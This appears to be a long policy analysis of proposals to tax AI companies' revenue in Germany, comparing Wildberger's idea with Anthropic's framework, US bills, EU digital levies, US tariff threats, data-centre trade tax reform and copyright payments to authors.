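Anthropic discussed an idea much closer to Wildberger's a year before he did. Its post *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (14 October 2025) collected proposals from economists and other researchers. One was a programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which would start at about $700 million a year. If the programme had to grow, the government could pay for it by taxing the AI-driven revenue of companies with a very high market value. Wildberger's October sentence also combined a tax on AI revenue with help for people changing jobs.

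Anthropic added that the proposals were not necessarily its own positions. But it said that taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small units of data that models process, "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue and profit.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, suggesting that the US government could take 3 percent of the revenue from model use and redistribute it, Osmonbekov reports. Amodei called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. In a June 2026 essay, he also raised the possibility of a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it, according to Fortune (2026).

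The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month is more cautious. It matches policies to the US unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, Anthropic recommends measures such as training grants and insurance against lower wages in a new job. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits. It considers levies on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", only if unemployment exceeds historical peaks. Even then, it lists them as candidates for research, alongside taxes on capital gains and consumption, and writes that it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. But it also promises to pay its "fair share".

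Germany is far from that worst case. Its unemployment rate was a little over 6 percent in 2025, roughly half the level of 2005. Anthropic recommends training grants now, among other measures, but does not propose an AI levy to pay for them.

Wildberger also wanted to wait before discussing a tax, but for economic growth rather than high unemployment. If AI brought strong growth and most displaced workers found new jobs, his condition would be met but Anthropic's would not. Retraining would need more money if many people lost their jobs while the economy stayed weak, which would meet only Anthropic's condition. Anthropic's condition therefore fits the purpose of Wildberger's tax better than his own does.

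### A token tax compared with an AI revenue tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists an AI revenue tax, a token tax and a digital services tax as separate options for American lawmakers. The first two are easy to confuse because the same companies would pay them. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. A country would collect it where customers use the AI, so Germany could apply it to a model running on servers in Virginia.

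When prices fall, a fixed tax per token gives the state a steadier income than a revenue tax, but it weighs most heavily on cheap models, which small firms are especially likely to use. Suppose a provider charges €10 for a million tokens. A fixed tax of 30 cents per million tokens and a 3 percent revenue tax would raise the same amount. If competition then cuts the price to €1, the revenue tax brings in only 3 cents, while the token tax still brings in 30 cents, which is now 30 percent of the price.

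Three Democratic members of the US House have combined the two approaches in a bill that would charge major AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or less, and would increase as it rose above that level. The money would fund jobs in fields such as housing construction and care. The token tax would probably raise less as token prices fell, unlike a fixed charge per token, because it is based on the tokens' value.

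The revenue option also covers certain transactions between affiliated companies, so it could apply when a corporation supplies its own model to a subsidiary. A tax on sales to outside customers would not cover that. A German law would need a similar rule to avoid favouring corporations that develop both the model and the finished product.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Fortune's questions about whether they supported such taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its token use. DuckDuckGo is investing in AI features, but Weinberg was not commenting on Germany.

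### Why a German tax would be different

The American proposals would spend the money in the United States, whereas a German tax would move money from American companies to the German budget. Amodei's willingness to pay 3 percent at home therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the same rate in Germany.

Anthropic writes that its principles are meant to apply globally, but that the right policies in each country will depend partly on where companies develop the models. The United States can tax AI companies' profits, their engineers' salaries and many of their investors' gains. Germany can tax little of this when the developer is foreign, so a tax on sales matters more to Germany than to the United States.

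Two countries might also tax the same sale. If the United States taxed its companies' worldwide AI revenue at 3 percent and Germany taxed sales to Germans at 3 percent, the tax on a €100 subscription in Munich would total €6. Tax treaties usually prevent countries from taxing the same income twice, but they generally do not cover taxes on revenue. The companies would have good reason to ask for an international agreement, or at least a credit for tax paid abroad.

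### What Washington has threatened

The main US tool against foreign digital taxes is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative investigate unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce, and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

In March 2021, during an earlier round of cases, the office proposed 25 percent tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It based the amounts on what each country's digital tax would collect from American companies, according to VATupdate's *USTR proposes 25% punitive tariff* (2021). VATupdate also reported that the office closed its cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU because they had not adopted or implemented such a tax. The United States then suspended retaliation in favour of talks on international tax rules. ITIF (2026),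 an American technology think tank that wants a much broader investigation, complained that those talks had still produced no results by March 2026.

Trump revived the dispute soon after returning to office. In February 2025 the White House told the Trade Representative to consider renewing the cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, and to look into Canada's tax. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech* quotes the list, which does not include Germany. That summer Trump put all countries with digital taxes "on notice".

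The results have been mixed. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The United Kingdom kept its tax when it agreed a trade deal with the United States that year. France has also kept its 3 percent tax, although Trump threatened in June 2026 to put a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne, as Feng (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

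Later that month, Trump extended the threat to EU countries that were still planning new digital services taxes. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a social media post in which he threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from those countries. Under the 2021 approach, Germany could have debated a tax with little risk until it passed a law, but after Trump's post even a published draft might start a dispute.

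*Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in April that his office had drafted possible Section 301 actions against digital trade barriers. In July, after the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital platforms, Trump announced an investigation of the EU and said he expected to impose high tariffs soon. *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers. The outcome of the investigation is unclear.

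Germany already faces a Section 301 case, which USTR (2026) opened on 18 June over the prices Germany pays for innovative medicines. It is unclear whether the US government has commented on Wildberger's idea. An AI revenue tax would be hard to distinguish from a digital services tax, since both charge large, mostly American companies on their sales in one country. The Trump administration would decide whether to treat them alike.

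### How much the threat constrains Berlin

Germany could bear US retaliation on the scale of 2021. If AI sales in Germany came to €10 billion a year, as in the earlier hypothetical example, a 3 percent tax would raise €300 million. The United States could collect the same amount with a 25 percent tariff on €1.2 billion of German goods, which is less than 1 percent of the roughly €150 billion that Germany exports to the United States each year.

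But the threats of 2026 are out of proportion to what the tax would raise. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all German exports to the United States would collect about €1.5 billion, five times what the tax would. A 100 percent tariff would stop much of the trade. American importers would share the cost, but German carmakers and machine builders would lose sales over a tax they did not owe. Feng quotes a trade specialist, Yan Guangpu, who warns that Section 301 can hit European export industries with little connection to technology.

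Washington could also retaliate against services. The Trade Representative's office has threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", including fees or restrictions on foreign services, against what it considers discrimination by the EU and its member states. TMTPost's headline names the German companies SAP and Siemens as possible targets. SAP earns roughly €11 billion a year in the United States, so a 3 percent fee on that revenue would cost it about €330 million, more than the German tax would raise in the example. A European Commission spokesperson responded to the threat by saying that EU rules apply equally and fairly to all companies, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

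The design of the tax could make this defence easier or harder. A high threshold would protect European start-ups, but the tax would then fall almost entirely on American companies, which would make it look discriminatory. Without a threshold, Germany could show that Mistral and Black Forest Labs paid the same rate, but the tax would also burden the companies Wildberger wants to help. Even then, the United States could call the tax unreasonable, because Section 301 does not require proof of discrimination.

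France's experience suggests that a government can keep a digital tax for years despite such threats. But Germany exports about three times as much to the United States as France does, and a tax that does not yet exist is easier to abandon than one that already brings in money. Wildberger has not publicly given tariffs as a reason for his retreat, but a finance minister would struggle to justify risking them for a few hundred million euros a year. The threat is therefore a stronger argument against a small national tax, which would be the easiest to introduce, than against one that Germany adopted together with other EU countries.

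## Did the proposal become policy?

As of early December 2026, the proposal has not become policy, and there is no known draft bill, finance ministry paper, coalition committee decision, budget entry or government answer to a parliamentary question on an AI tax. By 24 November, Wildberger was calling it a longer-term option. Four related measures have got further: a German levy on online platforms, an EU levy on digital revenue, a new way for municipalities to share trade tax from data centres, and EU payments from AI providers to authors. None of them would tax AI revenue to pay for retraining, and none is known to be in force.

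An unpublished paper on an AI tax may exist, since Klingbeil reportedly wants proposals examined and ministries often examine ideas internally before publishing anything. A budget entry is much less likely, because the finance ministry can't estimate the tax's revenue without a rate and a tax base, and nobody in the government has suggested either. In early December, the Greens were still calling for an AI tax as a new measure.

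| Measure | Who would pay | On what | For what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue tax (Wildberger) | Unclear, probably AI companies | Revenue from AI | Retraining | An idea without a draft |
| Digital levy (Weimer) | Large online platforms | Not settled | Media in Germany | Government still examining it |
| EU digital levy (Costa) | Tech companies above two revenue thresholds | 3% of revenue from certain digital services | EU budget | In a draft budget that leaders have not adopted |
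| New split of trade tax | Data centre operators, as now | Profit, as now | Towns that host data centres | Coalition committee decision of July 2026 |
| EU payment scheme | AI providers | Not known | Authors and media companies | German government called for it in November 2026 |

### Weimer's digital levy

In May 2025, Wolfram Weimer, the government's commissioner for culture and media, proposed a levy on large platforms such as Google's and Meta's. He thought a rate of 10 percent of revenue, twice that of Austria's advertising tax, would be moderate. He also raised the possibility of the companies voluntarily committing to pay. The proposal became known as the *Plattform-Soli*, a name used in *Diskussion um Digitalsteuern* (2025), a paper by the Startup Association (Bundesverband Deutsche Startups). The name alludes to the solidarity surcharge that Germans pay on income tax.

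The coalition had already agreed to something more cautious. On page 122 of their agreement, the CDU/CSU and the SPD committed only to examining a levy "for online platforms that use media content", as BVDW quotes it. The money is supposed to benefit the media, because platforms earn advertising revenue with the help of articles and programmes that others paid for.

This wording could cover some AI companies. A chatbot that answers questions by summarising newspaper articles uses media content, and a search engine that does the same is certainly an online platform. But a company that sells invoice-checking software uses no journalism, so it would owe nothing even if its product replaced thousands of clerks. The levy would not pay for those clerks to retrain either.

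A year and a half after Weimer's proposal, there is still no draft. On 2 December, *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* described the proposal as no more than a vague announcement so far. A spokeswoman for Weimer told the site that his office could give no details of a levy because the review and coordination within the government were still under way.

Part of the difficulty is legal. BVDW points to the EU's e-commerce directive, which subjects an online service mainly to the rules of the country where its provider is based. For Google and Meta, that is Ireland. BVDW argues that the European Court of Justice now allows national rules for platforms from other member states only under narrow conditions, so a German levy would be legally uncertain.

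That argument is stronger against a levy than against a tax, because the directive does not apply to taxation. The court has also accepted national taxes on revenue that fell mostly on foreign-owned companies, as in two Hungarian cases in 2020. Weimer could therefore avoid this problem by proposing an ordinary tax. But the finance ministry would have to draft it, it would have to fit one of the types of tax in the constitution, and the revenue would go into the general budget by default.

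### Costa's EU levy

The EU levy has moved fastest. António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings as President of the European Council, proposed it on 21 November in a compromise on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Companies would pay 3 percent of their annual net revenue from online advertising, digital intermediary services and user data, according to Tageblatt's *EU-Ratspräsident Costa schlägt Kompromiss vor, Berlin und Paris unzufrieden* (2026). Intermediary services include marketplaces that connect buyers and sellers. Only companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million worldwide and €50 million in the EU would owe the levy.

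Costa expects the levy to raise about €5 billion a year, which at a 3 percent rate implies taxable revenue of roughly €167 billion. His plan closely follows one that the European Commission proposed in 2018 but could not get adopted.

A digital tax looked unlikely as recently as the summer. The European Parliament had asked for levies on digital services, online gambling and cryptocurrency gains, as eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget* reports. The member states' draft budget in June left out all three, according to Butler (2026) in *EU Draft Budget Omits Digital Tax, Outlines New Revenues*.

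The Commission preferred a different charge, a "corporate contribution for Europe" (CORE). Every company with net revenue above €100 million would have paid a fixed €100,000 to €750,000 a year, depending on its size. In *Digitalsteuer über drei Ecken* (2026), Tomas Rudl notes that a charge based on revenue also reaches companies that hide their profits or forgo them in order to expand.

CORE was badly designed, however. A company with revenue just over €100 million would have paid about 0.1 percent of it, while a group with revenue of €100 billion would have paid less than 0.001 percent. Critics complained that it would burden mid-sized firms, and the German government opposed it. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reports that Costa replaced CORE with the digital levy.

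EU leaders discussed his draft in Brussels on 26 November. That night Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the digital tax had "broad support" but that there was "a lot of work ahead", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The next day Merz left early and the summit ended without a budget. According to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026), there is serious doubt about whether leaders can agree by the end of the year.

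Merz objected to the size of the budget. Costa had already cut about €204 billion from the Commission's plan of almost €2 trillion, and Merz wanted deeper cuts. But Germany had reportedly become more open to the digital levy, after years of helping to hold such a tax back. Merz is critical of taxing AI, but the levy's thresholds would spare nearly all German companies, and the whole EU would share the risk of American retaliation. Siegfried Mureșan, a Romanian member of the European Parliament's budget negotiating team, thinks American trade threats have become less likely since the US midterm elections in November.

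Germany also has a financial reason to like the levy. Germany pays about a quarter of the EU budget contributions that are based on the size of member states' economies. If the €5 billion replaced some of these contributions rather than financing extra spending, Germany would save around €1.2 billion a year. The finance minister could spend that on retraining, but could just as well spend it on roads or pensions.

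### Would the EU levy reach AI companies?

The digital tax would apply to some AI companies, but mostly on revenue that has little to do with selling AI. Google would pay tax on its search advertising whether or not a model helps choose the ads. Selling access to a model or a monthly chatbot subscription is not advertising, running a marketplace or trading in user data. The Commission's 2018 plan expressly excluded services whose main purpose was to supply digital content to users, and Costa's list appears to leave the same gap.

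Suppose a large American AI company takes in €1 billion from subscriptions in the EU and another €100 million from advertisements beside a free chatbot's answers. The EU levy would apply only to the advertising revenue, so the company would owe €3 million. It would owe €33 million under an AI revenue tax at the same rate, because that tax would also cover subscriptions.

The levy would at least apply to AI companies that move from subscriptions to advertising, but it would give companies that can choose between the two a small reason to prefer subscriptions.

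One option in the Startup Association's June 2025 paper is closer to what Wildberger said. It was a charge on software, cloud services and digital licences that customers in the EU buy from abroad. It would presumably have covered American AI subscriptions, but also ordinary office software, and a German AI company selling to German customers would have paid nothing. The association warned that the charge would make innovative tools more expensive for European start-ups. Costa left it out of his draft.

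### What an EU-wide tax would need

All 27 member states have to agree to an EU tax. The Commission's 2018 plan failed for this reason. By March 2019 the finance ministers were discussing a reduced version that covered only advertising, but Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland still refused. Ireland had an obvious interest, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there and pay tax on their profits there.

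Costa's levy would need this agreement more than once. The leaders must first adopt the budget unanimously, which would only start the legal work. According to *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, the draft calls for the EU institutions to begin work on a directive and agree on it in 2027 if possible. The member states would have to approve that directive unanimously and then write it into their own laws. If the revenue is to go to the EU, they must also unanimously change the rules on how the EU finances itself, and every country has to ratify that change, which in Germany requires a separate law.

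With so many steps, companies would be unlikely to pay anything when the new budget begins in January 2028. Rudl notes that the 2027 elections in France, Poland and Italy could also complicate the negotiations.

A group of at least nine countries can go ahead without the others under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Eleven countries, including Germany and France, received permission in 2013 to introduce a tax on financial transactions this way, but never agreed on how the tax should work.

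Nobody has formally proposed an EU-wide AI revenue tax, which would have to follow the same route. The quickest way would be to add AI services to Costa's list, because the Commission could then use his thresholds and rate and would only have to define the new service. But each addition gives governments another reason to object. France, for example, already taxes everything on the current list, but a charge on model access might affect the French company Mistral if it grew past the thresholds.

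### Could Germany go first?

Germany does not need permission from other EU member states to introduce a national tax. The Startup Association, which opposes digital taxes, acknowledges that Germany could introduce one by itself. France and Austria introduced their own digital taxes after the EU's attempt failed.

France's government presented its digital tax bill in March 2019, and the law was in force by the end of July, retroactive to January. It taxes revenue from targeted advertising, intermediary platforms and the sale of user data at 3 percent, and has recently raised roughly €700 million a year. Austria's parliament passed its tax in September 2019, and it has applied since January 2020.

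Austria adopted its narrower tax to close a gap in how it taxed advertising. Since 2000, it had charged 5 percent on advertising in newspapers, on posters, and on radio and television, but nothing on online advertising. The new tax applied the same rate online, so Austria could present it as equal treatment of Austrian publishers and American platforms. Germany could not easily make that argument because it has no such tax on traditional advertising.

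The Austrian tax raises a little over €100 million a year. Germany's economy is about nine times as large, so the same tax there might raise around €1 billion. This estimate is rough because German companies may spend proportionally more or less on online advertising than Austrian ones, but a platform tax would probably raise several times the €300 million from the earlier hypothetical tax on AI services.

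Neither country specifically taxes AI sales, but Germany could model a law on theirs and add chatbot subscriptions and model access to the list of taxed services. Drafting it would take months. But the coalition would have to support the tax and be willing to face US tariff threats without the rest of the EU.

BVDW opposes Germany introducing a tax on its own. It complains that national taxes in Europe differ in their tax base, scope, thresholds and aims, which causes companies legal uncertainty and extra administrative work. It would rather wait for the reform negotiated at the OECD, part of which was meant to replace national digital taxes. The complaint about differing rules is fair, and an AI tax designed only for Germany would add to the differences. The argument for waiting for the OECD is less convincing. Rudl thinks that agreement has failed in practice, because it cannot work without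 the United States and Trump has little interest in it.

A national tax might also be short-lived. If the EU levy came into force, Google could owe 3 percent to the EU and 10 percent under Weimer's plan on the same German advertisement. The government would probably want to avoid that, and Weimer's office may have little reason to finish a national levy while the EU is still discussing one. The office says it will examine the EU's plans with an open mind. A German tax on AI subscriptions would not overlap with the EU levy, which excludes them.

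### Trade tax from data centres

In July 2026 the coalition committee, where the leaders of the governing parties settle disputes, decided to change how municipalities share the trade tax from data centres. The shares currently depend on wages, so a town with a large data centre and few employees gets little. Of the four measures, this reform is the only change to Germany's own tax law that the coalition has decided on.

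Suppose a cloud company makes a taxable profit of €10 million. Its data centre is in a small town and accounts for 5 percent of its wages, and its offices are in a city and account for the other 95 percent. If both places charge a typical rate of 14 percent, the company owes €1.4 million. The town receives €70,000 of this and the city €1.33 million.

Germany already makes an exception for wind and solar farms, which have the same problem. Their operators divide nine tenths of the tax according to the generating capacity at each site and the rest according to wages. If the coalition applied a similar formula to the data centre's electrical capacity, the town would receive about €1.27 million and the city €133,000. It is unclear whether the coalition has chosen this formula or another.

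The company owes €1.4 million in both cases. The change moves revenue between municipalities without raising the total, apart from small differences where their tax rates differ. The reform is meant to encourage towns that had turned data centres away to welcome them, which could raise more revenue indirectly. The cities where the companies have their offices would lose revenue and can be expected to resist.

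The SPD wants this reform too. Frischholz writes that two of the eleven points in its September paper mention fair taxation, and that the paper makes a specific demand only on trade tax from data centres. He wrote on 13 October that the towns were not yet getting a fair share, so the new rule was not in force three months after the coalition's decision. It is not clear whether a bill has followed since then.

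Trade tax differs from an AI revenue tax in almost every other respect. It falls on the profit of the data centre's operator, and the data centre may store photographs and company accounts as well as run AI models. An American developer that serves German customers from Virginia does not pay trade tax.

### Payments to authors

The newest of the four measures is the only one aimed specifically at AI providers. On 27 November, Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reported that the German government wanted the EU to create a scheme under which AI providers would pay authors and media companies. The government's reason is that AI-generated texts, music and videos compete with those made by people. It is unclear how the scheme would calculate the payments or which providers would have to pay.

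Germany has long had a similar levy for private copying. Manufacturers and importers of smartphones, computers and printers pay a fixed amount per device, because people use these devices to copy protected works. Collecting societies, which manage authors' rights, distribute the money among their members. A scheme for AI could work in much the same way, but charge a share of revenue instead of an amount per device.

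An AI company would then notice little difference from a tax. If it sold €100 million of AI services and had to pay authors 2 percent of that, it would have €2 million less, as it would under a 2 percent AI revenue tax. But the money would go to the authors as payment for the use of their work, and the state would receive only the income tax on it.

Some recipients would be people whose jobs AI threatens. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator might receive a payment, which she could spend on learning another trade. An office clerk or a call-centre worker would get nothing, because neither has published work that a company could owe them for. Wildberger's proposal was meant to help workers like these.

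Ireland could block an EU tax on its own, but not this scheme. The EU can normally change copyright rules with the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states (55 percent of them, representing 65 percent of the population). However, the Commission would first have to propose a law, and so far the scheme is only a request from Germany.
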